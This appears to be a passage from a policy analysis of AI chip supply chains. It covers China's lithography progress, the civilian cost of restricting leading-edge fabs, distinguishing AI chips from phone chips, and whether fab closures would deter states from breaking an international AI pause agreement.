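All of China's advanced chips still depend on imported scanners, so Chinese toolmakers are trying to replace those too. In July 2026, a source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna had begun producing immersion machines. The plan was to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Potkin in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. ASML can build about 130 a year. The source said the Chinese machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan's analysts said that producing a handful of machines proves little about yield, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers.

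In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine filled a factory floor, according to climateerinvest's *Highest High Tech* (2025), which reprints the report's main points. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip, and TrendForce (2025) notes that the team had used components from older ASML systems. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. SemiWiki's copy of the story names the precision optics as a major remaining obstacle.

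A year later, nobody has publicly shown a chip from this machine. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* still described it in 2026 as a prototype with no chips, and most of the news has been about light sources. In October, the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a light source in Shanghai but did not switch it on. The company says it produces more than 15 watts and that 90 percent of its components are Chinese. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* explains that this figure makes the source look more powerful than it would by ASML's measure, because Langdao seems to measure power at the plasma, while ASML measures it after the collector mirror has gathered the light. Langdao's other numbers support this reading, since a 1,000-watt laser that turns 2 percent of its energy into EUV light would give about 20 watts at the plasma. Early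 machines in ASML's NXE:3400 series had 125 to 150 watts after the collector mirror, which was too little for mass production, and ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts in 2018 and 2019.

Specialists are mostly unimpressed. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul. He compares the announced work to that of a South Korean company that makes EUV sources for inspection equipment and has printed a pattern with one. He says that result has little significance for commercial production. He also recalls a Chinese DUV machine that caused a stir some years ago but that, as far as he knows, no fab has used in volume. He suspects China wants to persuade other governments that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to domestic pressure on state-funded projects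 to show results.

ASML and ZEISS are sceptical too. In 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, says that Chinese chip technology is 10 to 15 years behind because it lacks EUV. Rahmoune's *Machine EUV* (2026) reports that the head of ZEISS estimates about 15 years. Both know the machines better than almost anyone, but Fouquet's figure should carry limited weight as a forecast. He gave the same figure in 2024, so either China has made no progress since then or the figure is only a rough impression.

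Low and colleagues make the most careful argument for a late date. They define success as large-scale commercial production and start from ASML's history. In 2006 ASML shipped tools that were arguably pre-commercial, and a chipmaker first used EUV commercially 13 years later. If the Shenzhen prototype of early 2025 is comparable to those tools, the same interval leads to 2038, consistent with their estimate of the late 2030s. They treat this as an anchor rather than a final forecast. China could be faster than ASML because it has state backing and can follow a path ASML had to find, but it could be slower because it has to replace thousands of specialised suppliers.

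Most of the predicted dates are compatible, because people who expect success sooner usually mean a less demanding milestone. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicts "pre-commercial" Chinese EUV machines by 2030, a term that would have described ASML's own machines for 13 years. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese industry alliance, told Zhang that the country's lithography equipment would become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030, but he didn't say which kind of equipment.

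| Who | Immersion DUV made in China | EUV made in China |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, cited in TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) | High-volume production in 2 to 5 years | Unlikely within a decade |
| Low and colleagues | Large-scale use at 7 nm in the mid-2030s | Large-scale use in the late 2030s |
| Patel | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
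| People close to the Shenzhen project | – | Working chips by 2030 |

For an agreement, "large-scale commercial use" may be too strict a test, because a government in a hurry would accept a machine that no company would buy. Suppose the Shenzhen team had a machine that exposed 250 wafers a day, a tenth of the cautious figure used earlier for ASML's. At 960,000 exposures per million AI processors, it would print about 95,000 processors a year, or 220,000 H100e if yields were as good as TSMC's. China already makes more than twice that with DUV machines. A crude EUV machine would add to that output, but China would need several of them, or much faster ones, to increase it greatly.

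### Other ways around EUV

EUVIC Optics, a Chinese company that raised about $7 million in 2026, makes EUV light with solid-state lasers instead of the usual carbon dioxide lasers, and uses a mirror built from many small segments. Its founder says the prototype is already good enough to inspect chips for defects and to develop photoresists, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). Both tasks need much less power than printing wafers.

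Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned stamp into a liquid resist and hardens it, instead of projecting an image with light. The Japanese company Canon put such a machine on the market in 2023 and claims that it can print features fine enough for 5 nm chips. Because the stamp touches the wafer, particles can damage it, and a damaged stamp repeats the same defect on every die. Memory chips tolerate such defects better than processors do. X-ray lithography uses wavelengths even shorter than EUV. IBM and others worked on it in the 1980s and 1990s but gave it up. In 2025 the American start-up Substrate announced that it had revived the idea, with a particle accelerator as the X-ray source. Neither method is known to print AI processors in volume, but an agreement that covered only "EUV machines" would not apply to either.

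Huawei mainly hopes to stack dies instead of printing finer features. Its LogicFolding technique splits a processor between two dies and bonds them face to face, and the company aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. The first AI chip to use it should arrive in 2030. Ahmad and Wagner point out that this density is the number of transistors per unit of package area, and that the features on each layer are no finer than before. Stacking can make a chip faster and more efficient, but because two layers take twice as much wafer, it does little to help a state that has too few good wafers.

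### Whether to cover immersion machines

Rebuilding a closed EUV industry would take about seven years by the earlier estimate. A state that left such an agreement could make AI chips during those years if it still had DUV fabs. The table shows the stock it could build with DUV if it started with no AI chips and retired a fifth of its stock each year. Time is counted from the first finished chips, which would appear about eight months after the state started the wafers. The 1.7 million H100e in the third column is roughly what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

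| Yearly output by DUV | Basis | Time to 1.7 million H100e | Stock after seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million H100e | China in 2026, own memory | 5 years | 2 million |
| 1 million | Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2028 | 2 years | 4 million |
| 5 million | About half of SMIC's 2026 wafers, ample memory | 4 months | 20 million |
| 15 million | Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 | 6 weeks | 59 million |

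The value of an EUV measure therefore depends on how much computing power the state wants and when it leaves. If the target is 50 million H100e, the world's estimated stock at the end of 2026, China cannot reach it by its present DUV route, because at 1 million a year the stock levels off at 5 million. The EUV measure then adds its full seven years of delay. If the state needs only as much computing power as one large developer has, the delay is between one and six years, and it shrinks as Chinese memory production grows. For a state with TSMC's engineers, the delay might be little more than the time needed to convert production lines and finish the first wafers.

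Negotiators could also cover immersion machines. ASML has about 99 percent of that market, according to Low and colleagues, so its records would list nearly all of them. But removing only some of the machines would fail, as it would with EUV, because a few are enough to make many advanced chips. At 12.5 H100e per wafer, the processors for 1 million H100e take 80,000 wafers. If each wafer needs 60 immersion exposures (an assumed figure) and a scanner makes 5,000 a day, three scanners could do the work in under a year. China has around 350. The parties would therefore have to remove almost every immersion machine in the world, and those machines also print most of the layers in ordinary chips. Stopping only new sales and repairs, as the MATCH Act would do for China, would leave existing machines in use for years.

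A limit on HBM would be less drastic, and it would be effective because HBM is Huawei's current bottleneck. But half of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 do not use HBM. These chips are worse at generating text, which requires reading the model from memory repeatedly, but they compute just as fast. The limit would therefore have to cover any large processor with a lot of fast memory attached.

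The remaining option is an agreement that lets immersion machines run and has inspectors check what the fabs print with them, as it would for a production cap. This would be difficult because there are so many sites. A handful of companies have EUV machines in their fabs, but many more have immersion scanners, and Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, on the government's instructions. Inspectors could start with fabs that have both immersion scanners and the etching and deposition tools for quadruple patterning. They would have to add others as the process spread, including any that used Aishengna's machines, which would not appear in ASML's records.

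## What civilian users of advanced chips would lose

The machines that print AI chips also print chips for phones, PCs, servers and cars. How much civilian users would lose depends on which production an agreement restricts. A limit on AI chips alone might make phones cheaper, while stopping all EUV production would end the supply of processors for the best phones and for many PCs and servers. But the more civilian production an agreement allows, the faster a state that left the agreement could make AI chips again.

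### Who uses leading-edge wafers

In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue, phones 21 percent and cars 4 percent, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). Small connected devices brought in 5 percent in the second quarter, according to TSMC (2026). TSMC does not list defence separately, so the military share is unknown.

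High-performance computing also includes processors for PCs, ordinary servers and networking equipment. According to SemiWiki's copy of TSMC's January call with investors, AI accelerators, the company's term for AI chips, made up a "high-teens" percentage of revenue in 2025. That was about a third of the high-performance computing share, which was 57 percent of revenue in the third quarter of that year. Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı* reports that the phone share fell from 30 to 21 percent over the next twelve months. But TSMC's total revenue grew by 41 percent in dollars, so phone revenue stayed just under $10 billion a quarter.

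AI accounts for a smaller share of TSMC's wafers than of its revenue, partly because AI chip designers also pay TSMC for packaging, which Epoch AI prices at $12,000 to $17,000 per packaging wafer. The largest AI chip designers used 10 to 12 percent of leading-edge wafers in 2025, but this was only 2 or 3 percent of TSMC's wafers across all nodes, since the company ships around 4 million a quarter.

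The 2025 share is already out of date. SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that in 2026 phones will use 437,000 3 nm wafers and AI will use just under 60 percent of the total, counting the server processors and networking chips that work alongside AI chips. TrendForce reports that 3 nm capacity rose from about 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026 to 160,000 or more in the second quarter, which suggests about 1.9 million for the year. Phones would then use 23 percent, leaving about 18 percent for PCs and everything else. If 5 nm output stayed at its 2025 level of about 2.2 million wafers, AI would use at least a quarter of the two nodes' combined output.

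About four-fifths of new phones rely on nodes other than 3 nm, many of them older. A wafer holds roughly 400 to 550 working phone processors, depending on their size, so 437,000 wafers supply 175 to 240 million phones. The market research firm IDC expects phone makers to ship 1.09 billion phones in 2026, according to 72news.ru's *Спрос ИИ на память обвалил мировой прогноз поставок смартфонов*.

Cars use some advanced chips too. TSMC's annual report describes 2025 as the company's fifth year of volume production of 7 nm chips for cars and consumer electronics. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, also lists cars among the uses of 3 nm chips, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026).

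### Who uses advanced memory

AI's share of memory also depends on whether it is measured in wafers or bits. DRAM is the working memory in phones, PCs and servers, and HBM is a stacked form of it. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM will take 22 percent of the three largest makers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 but supply only 9 percent of the bits, because it needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM.

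Chiam and colleagues estimate that halving shipments of consumer devices would free 14 percent of DRAM, which implies that those devices use about 28 percent. Pant (2026), in Gartner's *Forecast*, estimates that servers of all kinds use 38 percent of DRAM bits. IDC attributes about half of memory capacity to AI-related orders, and Tom's Hardware reported that data centres would use up to 70 percent of the memory made in 2026. These higher estimates may include flash storage, or count capacity instead of bits, so they do not necessarily contradict Pant's.

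How much memory needs EUV is less clear, but closing EUV production would stop the newest DRAM and leave the older kinds.

| Measure | AI's share |
|---|---|
| TSMC revenue, 2025 | High teens (percent) |
| All TSMC wafers, 2025 | 2–3% |
| Leading-edge logic wafers, 2025 | 10–12% |
| 3 nm wafers, 2026, including server processors and networking | Just under 60% |
| DRAM wafers, end of 2026, HBM only | 22% |
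| DRAM bits, end of 2026, HBM only | 9% |

### What recent shortages show

In 2021, carmakers stopped assembly lines for lack of chips that often cost only a few dollars. A missing chip can cost its buyer far more than its price, because a nearly finished car is worth little until the part arrives. Most of the missing chips came from older nodes that don't use EUV, so ending EUV production would not stop their manufacture. But it could cause a similar shortage indirectly if phone and PC makers moved to older production lines and outbid carmakers for capacity. The 2021 shortage also arose partly because carmakers cancelled orders early in the pandemic and later wanted the chips. An agreement could reduce that kind of disruption by announcing its limits in advance.

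The memory shortage of 2026 shows how sharply prices rise when buyers can't easily do without a component. Pant forecast a DRAM shortfall of only 6.3 percent and a price increase of 125 percent. By the third quarter, phone makers were paying about 350 percent more for memory than a year earlier, and phone shipments had fallen 22 percent, the largest drop in IDC's records, according to IT-Online's *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (2026).

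Makers of cheap phones suffered most. Apple's shipments fell 4 percent and Samsung's 6 percent, while Xiaomi's, OPPO's and vivo's fell 29 to 35 percent. Apple and Samsung had 37 percent of the market a year earlier but accounted for only 8 percent of the drop. They could pass some of the cost on to customers, and Tom's Guide's *Global smartphone shipments plunge a record 22%* (2026) reports a $100 price increase for the iPhone 18 Pro. Buyers of cheap phones have less money to spare, so a general shortage of advanced chips would probably hurt poorer countries most.

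*Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecasts an average phone price of $581, up 27.6 percent. IDC has since revised the drop in shipments to 14 percent. If both figures hold, people would spend about 10 percent more in total on 14 percent fewer phones (1.276 × 0.86 ≈ 1.10). The average price rises partly because cheap models disappear, and part of the extra spending is a gain for memory makers rather than a loss to the economy.

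IDC expects phone shipments to fall by another 12.6 percent in 2027, to about a quarter below their 2025 level. PC shipments would fall to 227 million, the fewest since 2005. Non-AI servers also cost more. Creative Strategies' *Memory's $200B Inflection* (2026) estimates that memory rose from about 30 percent of a standard server's parts cost to 65–70 percent in under two years. Deloitte (2026) also expects higher prices for telecommunications equipment, and doesn't expect new memory plants to add supply until 2029 or 2030.

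This memory shortage is a misleading guide to the effects of a limit on AI chips, because demand for AI caused it and the limit would relieve it. Closing EUV production would probably do more harm than the shortage suggests. A phone maker that is short of memory can install less, and TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) reports that buyers are choosing smaller modules, but every phone needs a complete processor.

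### Three ways to draw the line

A cap on all wafers at a node would drive out phone makers long before AI companies, which can pay much more per wafer. If a cap raised the price of a wafer from $20,000 to $200,000, each of the about 50 working H100 processors on it would cost $3,600 more. That is 9 percent of the H100's price, which is $40,000 according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Spread over 400 phone processors, the same increase would add $450 to the cost of each, which is 77 percent of the price of an average phone.

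Many civilian users would have alternatives if the cap covered only one node. Chiam and colleagues expect customers who can't get enough 3 nm wafers to keep existing products on sale for longer or move directly to 2 nm. These users would face slower improvement and higher prices, although small increases in wafer prices matter little. At 400 processors per wafer, a 15 percent increase in the price of a $20,000 wafer adds about $7.50 to a phone.

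An agreement could also restrict only processes that phones don't need. TSMC is designing its upcoming A16 process for high-performance computing, and SemiAnalysis expects that phone chips won't use it. The next process, A14, will be used for both phones and high-performance computing, but high-performance chips will have a separate variant. Banning A16 and that variant would have almost no effect on phones. It would affect some server processors, and AI companies could still use 3 nm and 2 nm.

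A limit on AI chips alone would still let other customers buy chips, and it would free memory for them. If makers used all their HBM wafers for ordinary DRAM, the supply of ordinary DRAM would grow by about 28 percent (1 / 0.78 ≈ 1.28). That is several times the present shortfall, so prices would probably fall sharply. Companies that had invested in AI would bear the losses. Deloitte expects the largest cloud companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2026, and memory sales to pass $1 trillion in 2027, up from $230 billion in 2025. Much of the money from cancelled investments could be used for other things. The lasting loss would be the AI services that the unbuilt chips could have run, some of them harmless and valuable. The notes to the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describe this as the main drawback of banning new AI chips.

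Closing all EUV production would end the manufacture of chips at 5 nm and below. These chips brought in 69 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or as much as $32 billion. At that rate, they bring in nearly $130 billion a year, before counting Samsung, Intel and the memory makers. The products that contain the chips are worth far more. By IDC's figures, phones alone sell for around $630 billion a year, though only some of them depend on EUV.

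Designers could move many of these products back to 7 nm, but TSMC does not have enough 7 nm capacity. Its 3 nm and 5 nm lines made about 1.28 million and 2.17 million wafers in 2025. At the transistor densities given earlier (224, 138 and 108 million per square millimetre for 3 nm, 5 nm and improved 7 nm), making the same number of transistors at 7 nm would take:

1.28 × 224 / 108 + 2.17 × 138 / 108 ≈ 5.4 million wafers a year

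Excluding the tenth that goes to AI, replacing the lost output would take about 4.9 million 7 nm wafers a year. The 7 nm node brings in about 10 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue, so at an assumed $10,000 a wafer, TSMC makes fewer than 2 million a year. Even if it stopped making all its current products on those lines, it could replace only about two-fifths of the lost output. TSMC could convert its EUV fabs to 7 nm with DUV machines, but multiple patterning would require many more scanners. Designers would more likely remove features than double the size of their chips, which would reduce the gap.

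| | Cap on all wafers at a node | Limit on AI chips only | Closing all EUV production |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Products whose makers are outbid | AI chips above the limit | All chips at 5 nm and below, newest memory |
| What moves to another node | Mostly phone and PC chips | Nothing | Phone, PC, server and networking chips, mostly to 7 nm |
| Prices | Higher for phones and PCs | Lower for memory, higher for AI computing | Much higher for most electronics |
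| Speed and energy use | Slower improvement | No loss outside AI | Phones fall back to about 2018–19 |

### Whether consumers would lose only AI

Krueger thinks ordinary consumers would lose little if states dismantled the AI chip supply chain. He writes on his blog, The Real Artificial Intelligence, that reversing a decade of progress in AI hardware would mainly deprive them of AI, since phones and laptops "haven't really improved much recently."

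This is right for a limit on AI chips alone, which would probably leave phone buyers better off than they are now. It is partly right about performance even if fabs close. Most phones already work without a 3 nm processor, and many people are keeping their old phones longer as prices rise. People could still browse, navigate and make video calls on a phone with a 7 nm processor.

Energy efficiency would suffer more. With chips made on older nodes, phones would run down their batteries faster, and ordinary data centres would need more servers and electricity for the same work. Consumers would pay for those servers and that electricity through the websites and services they use. The increase in energy use would be smaller than the gap between Huawei's and Apple's phone processors suggests, since core design accounts for some of that gap.

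The claim fails mainly because closing the leading-edge fabs would remove far more production than the remaining lines could replace, so consumers would face a severe shortage as well as slower devices. Going back a full decade would be harder still, because in 2016 even 7 nm production was two years away. Krueger also suggests that governments could close mines that supply high-quality silicon. A commenter on his post asks whether he means to shut down TSMC entirely, and notes that closing the mines would affect everything made with such silicon. Krueger's estimate of the cost makes sense only if phones and laptops remain in production, which would require many advanced fabs to stay open.

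### Telling AI chips from phone chips

Any plan that spares civilian chips depends on inspectors being able to tell them from restricted ones. According to the notes to the draft treaty, which MIRI supports, AI chips are "easily differentiated" from phone chips by their high-bandwidth memory and matrix circuits.

Today's typical AI chips and phone processors are easy to tell apart as dies on the wafer, and a finished AI chip costs many times as much as a phone. Matrix circuits are weaker evidence that a chip is meant for AI, because modern phone processors have small ones too. Inspectors would need to measure how much of the chip the circuits take up.

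Chips between the two extremes are harder to classify. Gaming cards and workstation chips have large dies and matrix circuits but usually no HBM, and half of Huawei's expected AI chips for 2026 don't use HBM either. AI systems also need chips that don't train models themselves, such as Nvidia's Vera server processor and several networking chips, which Chiam and colleagues count in AI's share of 3 nm. Some of these chips also suit ordinary data centres, so banning them would affect civilian users.

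A small die can also belong to an AI chip. TSMC makes the base dies for some HBM stacks at 3 nm, and designers can divide a processor into many small dies that are joined only during packaging. An inspector who looked for large dies on wafers could miss both. Inspectors would learn how the dies fit together by checking the packaging plant, and what each die was for by checking the masks.

MIRI's claim holds for phones but not for all civilian chips. Companies would have a strong reason to redesign their chips, since a processor just below the limit could sell for a high price.

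### Turning a phone-chip line back to AI

A fab that makes phone processors keeps its machines maintained, its staff practiced and its yields high. To make AI chips on the same node, it needs different masks and a working design, but not a new process.

New AI chip designs regularly go into production on lines that already make phone chips. Amazon's Trainium3 began production at 3 nm in early 2026, and in March Chiam and colleagues expected output to increase greatly in the second half of the year. Nvidia has also moved from one AI chip to another within the 5 nm process family. Epoch AI estimates that it sold about 680,000 H200s in the last quarter of 2024, more than half of its AI chips by number. A year later, the B300 made up 63 percent. Such a change can go wrong even for an experienced company. Nvidia had prepared the newer design in advance, but its first Blackwell chips had low packaging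 yields until it changed a mask.

These cases and the earlier production times suggest the following estimates. The second row includes one or two months for masks and up to four months for a test batch. The design time in the third row is an assumption.

| What the state still has | What it has to do | Time to first AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Proven AI design and masks for the line | Start wafers, then package the chips | About 6 months |
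| Design for the same node, but no proven masks | Make masks, run a test batch, start production | About a year |
| Phone designs only | Design an AI processor first | 2 to 3 years |

The first row is the most realistic for a state with a large chip industry, unless an agreement requires companies to destroy old masks and designs. Even then, inspectors could hardly confirm that none remained, because masks are small and design files are easy to copy.

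Chipmaking capacity would not limit the state for long. TSMC's customers outside AI used about 3.1 million leading-edge wafers in 2025. At 50 H100-equivalents (H100e) per wafer, about a fifth of those wafers could supply the processors for 33 million H100e a year, the world's estimated output in 2026. By comparison, a demolished fab takes two to three and a half years to rebuild and return to volume production.

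Memory and packaging would need to keep up. DRAM makers can switch part of their production between HBM and ordinary memory, and TrendForce expects them to do so according to which pays better. To make HBM, they would also need the equipment that stacks it, which might be gone after a long halt. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia turned to the contractor Amkor to package H200s for China. An agreement could require removing stacking and packaging equipment with little harm to phones, but the state could replace much of it while the first wafers were still in the fab.

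### Phones and computers as a source of AI computing power

If phones and PCs remain in production, a state might try to train AI on them. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, considers this in Plan A, its proposal for a US-China agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan estimates that training one frontier model would require linking together 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers.

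IDC's figures imply sales of about 1.27 billion phones and nearly 300 million PCs in 2025. If devices last four years, about 6 billion are in use, and 5 to 10 percent of them would be roughly 300 to 600 million. IDC expects only 213 million phones to ship in China in 2027. Even the Chinese government would need more devices than the country's phone market supplies in a year, and Astral Codex Ten argues that it couldn't recruit them secretly.

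Phones have little memory and slow connections, so they would spend most of a training run waiting for data. Their raw speed is a lesser obstacle. Training a model of Grok 4's size in three months takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 0.14 trillion for each of 450 million devices, and the processors in flagship phones are rated at tens of trillions. Plan A presumably allows for a larger model, heavy losses from linking the devices, or both. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful training run spread over separate sites reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and that run used AI chips rather than phones.

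A state with a chip industry could divert new phone processors at the factory, which would be easier than collecting phones. Building them into servers with fast connections between them would avoid some of the losses but not the shortage of memory on each chip. Inspectors who counted only AI chips would miss this. To detect it, they would have to notice that large numbers of phone processors never reached phones.

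The estimate also depends on how many devices the world makes. If production rose far enough, one actor might gather the equivalent of 5 to 10 percent of today's devices without attracting attention. Plan A therefore proposes further rules if consumer hardware production seems on track to double. Governments could introduce cap-and-trade, which limits total production and lets manufacturers buy and sell shares of that limit. They could also have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that the chips can't train AI, and then allow unlimited production of them. Astral Codex Ten expects production to double in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or earlier if advanced AI sets off an economic boom.

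## Whether longer rebuild times make an agreement hold

The argument for closing fabs is partly that it would deter states from leaving the agreement. A state that left would rebuild its chip supply slowly, so other governments would notice during the rebuilding and respond before it gained anything important. Each government could foresee this, so none would have much reason to leave.

A long rebuild time only delays a state that leaves the agreement. For that delay to make the agreement hold, other governments must notice the rebuilding, have an effective response and be willing to use it. The delay also matters only if the state needs new chips, and it could start training on the chips it already has the day it leaves.

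### The advantage of leaving first

Suppose two states have closed their fabs, and each would need 36 months to bring them back. One starts in secret, and the other notices four months later and starts too. The first state finishes four months ahead. If both had needed ten years, it would still have finished four months ahead. In general:

head start = time before the rival notices + rival's rebuild time − own rebuild time

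When both sides rebuild at the same speed, the head start from breaking the agreement depends only on how long the rival takes to notice. A long rebuild still helps. A government that breaks the agreement has to pay for years before it gains anything, and in that time it may change its mind or lose office. Its rivals have longer to notice and negotiate, and they can refuse to sell it machines, which works well against a state that depends on ASML and ZEISS.

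But states would probably not rebuild at the same speed. By the earlier estimates, replacing a demolished fab takes an experienced team 2 to 3.5 years and an inexperienced one about 4 to 5.7. If both started at the same time, the experienced team would finish around two years ahead. Harsher measures can widen this gap. If one state needs two years and the other three, a measure that doubles both times also doubles the faster state's lead, from one year to two. The slower state would then have more reason to start rebuilding first, in case the other was about to.

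Negotiators should therefore compare the parties' rebuild times as well as lengthen them. For example, an agreement could require an experienced chipmaker to close its fabs more thoroughly than a beginner, though the experienced party would not welcome this.

### Whether others would notice

Rebuilding a large fab in secret looks nearly impossible. MIRI's notes to the draft treaty, *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, describe the chip supply chain as relatively easy to monitor and hard to replicate in secret.

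However, a fab built only for AI would be much smaller, and a state could install machines that never appeared in ASML's records. A Chinese team in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine most of a year before the public learned of it, though foreign governments may have known sooner.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker 2023) explains that in nuclear inspections, states declare all their nuclear material and inspectors check the declared sites with measurements and surveillance. Early safeguards repeatedly missed sites that states had not declared. Later systems have had no known major failures, which is encouraging, although some failures may have gone undetected. Verifying an agreement on chips would likewise require searching for undeclared machines as well as counting declared ones.

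Other states also have to discover a violation early enough to respond. They have about six months before the first AI chips appear if the violator restarts an idle fab, but only as long as the training and research take if it uses chips it already has.

### Gan's model of a shrinking response time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long others have to respond when one country breaks an agreement. In the model, two countries pause AI development when the follower is six months behind the leader. The follower then secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused. Gan calculates when the follower catches up, and whether inspections that both sides would pay for could deter it from resuming.

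The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that reach it from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. It provides 81 percent of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap narrows, so the last part of the catch-up is slow. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the catch-up time in months would be:

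T = ln(1 + u) / δ

δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, here 0.106, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the start, here 4.4. That gives about 16 months. In the full model, growing compute and better AI tools speed up the follower's research and shorten the time to 12 months.

In the model, compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the follower's research speed doubles every year. A follower that breaks the agreement later faces the same gap but has more chips to close it. Its catch-up time falls to 8.61 months if it breaks the agreement one year into the pause, and to 5.74 months after two years. An inspection system that took ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

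Gan then gives each outcome a payoff. Both countries get 2.5 if they cooperate and 1.0 if they race. A country that breaks out without an answer gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts and both get the racing payoff. With a probability p of being caught in time, breaking out is not worthwhile if:

3.2 − 2.2p ≤ 2.5, so p ≥ 0.32

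A one-in-three chance of discovery is therefore enough to deter a breakout. This is a weak standard, since a government that tried anyway would succeed about two times in three.

As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep the same chance of success. But each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and will not spend more than that on inspections. At the assumed cost, the inspections needed to deter a breakout reach that limit when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspections could still deter a breakout, but both countries would find them too expensive.

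These dates are illustrative because the payoffs and inspection costs are invented. According to a companion paper, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the lead and the catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, which judged the leading country to be four to eight months ahead and about a year from being caught if it stopped. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Cooperation lasts until at least month 31.8 if inspections cost half as much, but never starts if they cost twice as much. If the leader needs two months to restart, the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

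The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause decides the outcome. Yet in the same calibration, a leader that ignored a breakout and waited out the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only being first to build that AI matters, the follower gains much less by breaking out. Even when the conditions for cooperation hold, both countries may race, because neither wants to be the only one waiting.

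An agreement may also fail because the leader is unwilling to respond to a violation. Gan reruns the model with the scenario's own catastrophe risks, 80 percent for a race and 2.3 percent for a 36-month pause. At those risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. The governments most convinced that AI is dangerous may therefore be the least able to deter others by threatening to build it. They would need a response other than racing, such as cutting off the violator's supplies.

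### What a limit on chip output would change

In Gan's model, cooperation eventually ends because compute keeps growing, and fab measures limit that growth. The paper does not model a cap on chip output. Its closest result is for faster growth, where compute doubles every three months and cooperation ends at month 10.9 instead of 18.9.

Gan's equation for the follower can still be applied to other growth paths. The table uses the earlier figures for the world's installed stock: 50 million H100e at the start, output of 33 million a year, and a fifth of the stock retiring each year. It assumes that each country's compute changes in proportion to the world's. The second column is Gan's own result, and the others are rough extensions of it.

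| Breakout begins | Compute doubles every six months | Output frozen at 33 million a year | Stock held steady | No new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 months | 14 months | 15 months | 16 months |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months | 13 months | 15 months | 17 months |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months | 13 months | 15 months | 18 months |

With limited output, every catch-up time stays well above the 6.89 months needed for cooperation. Even with output frozen at 33 million a year, the stock levels off and the catch-up time never falls below about 11 months. On these assumptions, a fairly mild cap would keep the catch-up time above the minimum, and closing every fab would lengthen it by only a few more months.

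This is the best support the model offers for fab measures, but it depends on how many chips each side holds during the pause. The calculation does not include the time needed to rebuild a fab. Slow rebuilding could even make it harder to respond to a violation. With a steady stock of chips, the leader could take about eight months to restart (15 minus 6.9) and still deter a breakout. That is enough time to bring stored chips back into service, but far too little to rebuild a fab. Each side would therefore have to keep enough working chips to respond to a violation, which conflicts with the aim of leaving nobody with enough to build dangerous AI.

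A cap also adds little response time if there was too little to begin with. In Gan's analysis, a follower that has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research catches up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for cooperation at the baseline inspection cost. Holding compute steady would extend that to only about five months. An agreement between near equals would need cheaper inspections, or a response that did not depend on catching the violator so soon. If China closes the gap in chips, fab measures will do less to deter it from breaking an agreement.

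### Plan A and the surge after a pause

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to chips. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends the plan rather than predicts it. The US and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the plan would hold back software from about 2030 while computing power kept growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

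Astral Codex Ten describes an arrangement in which chip factories would stay open under supervision. The factories, their customers and data centres would all register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the US or China halt them at any time. Companies would have to publish their research methods but could keep the trained models.

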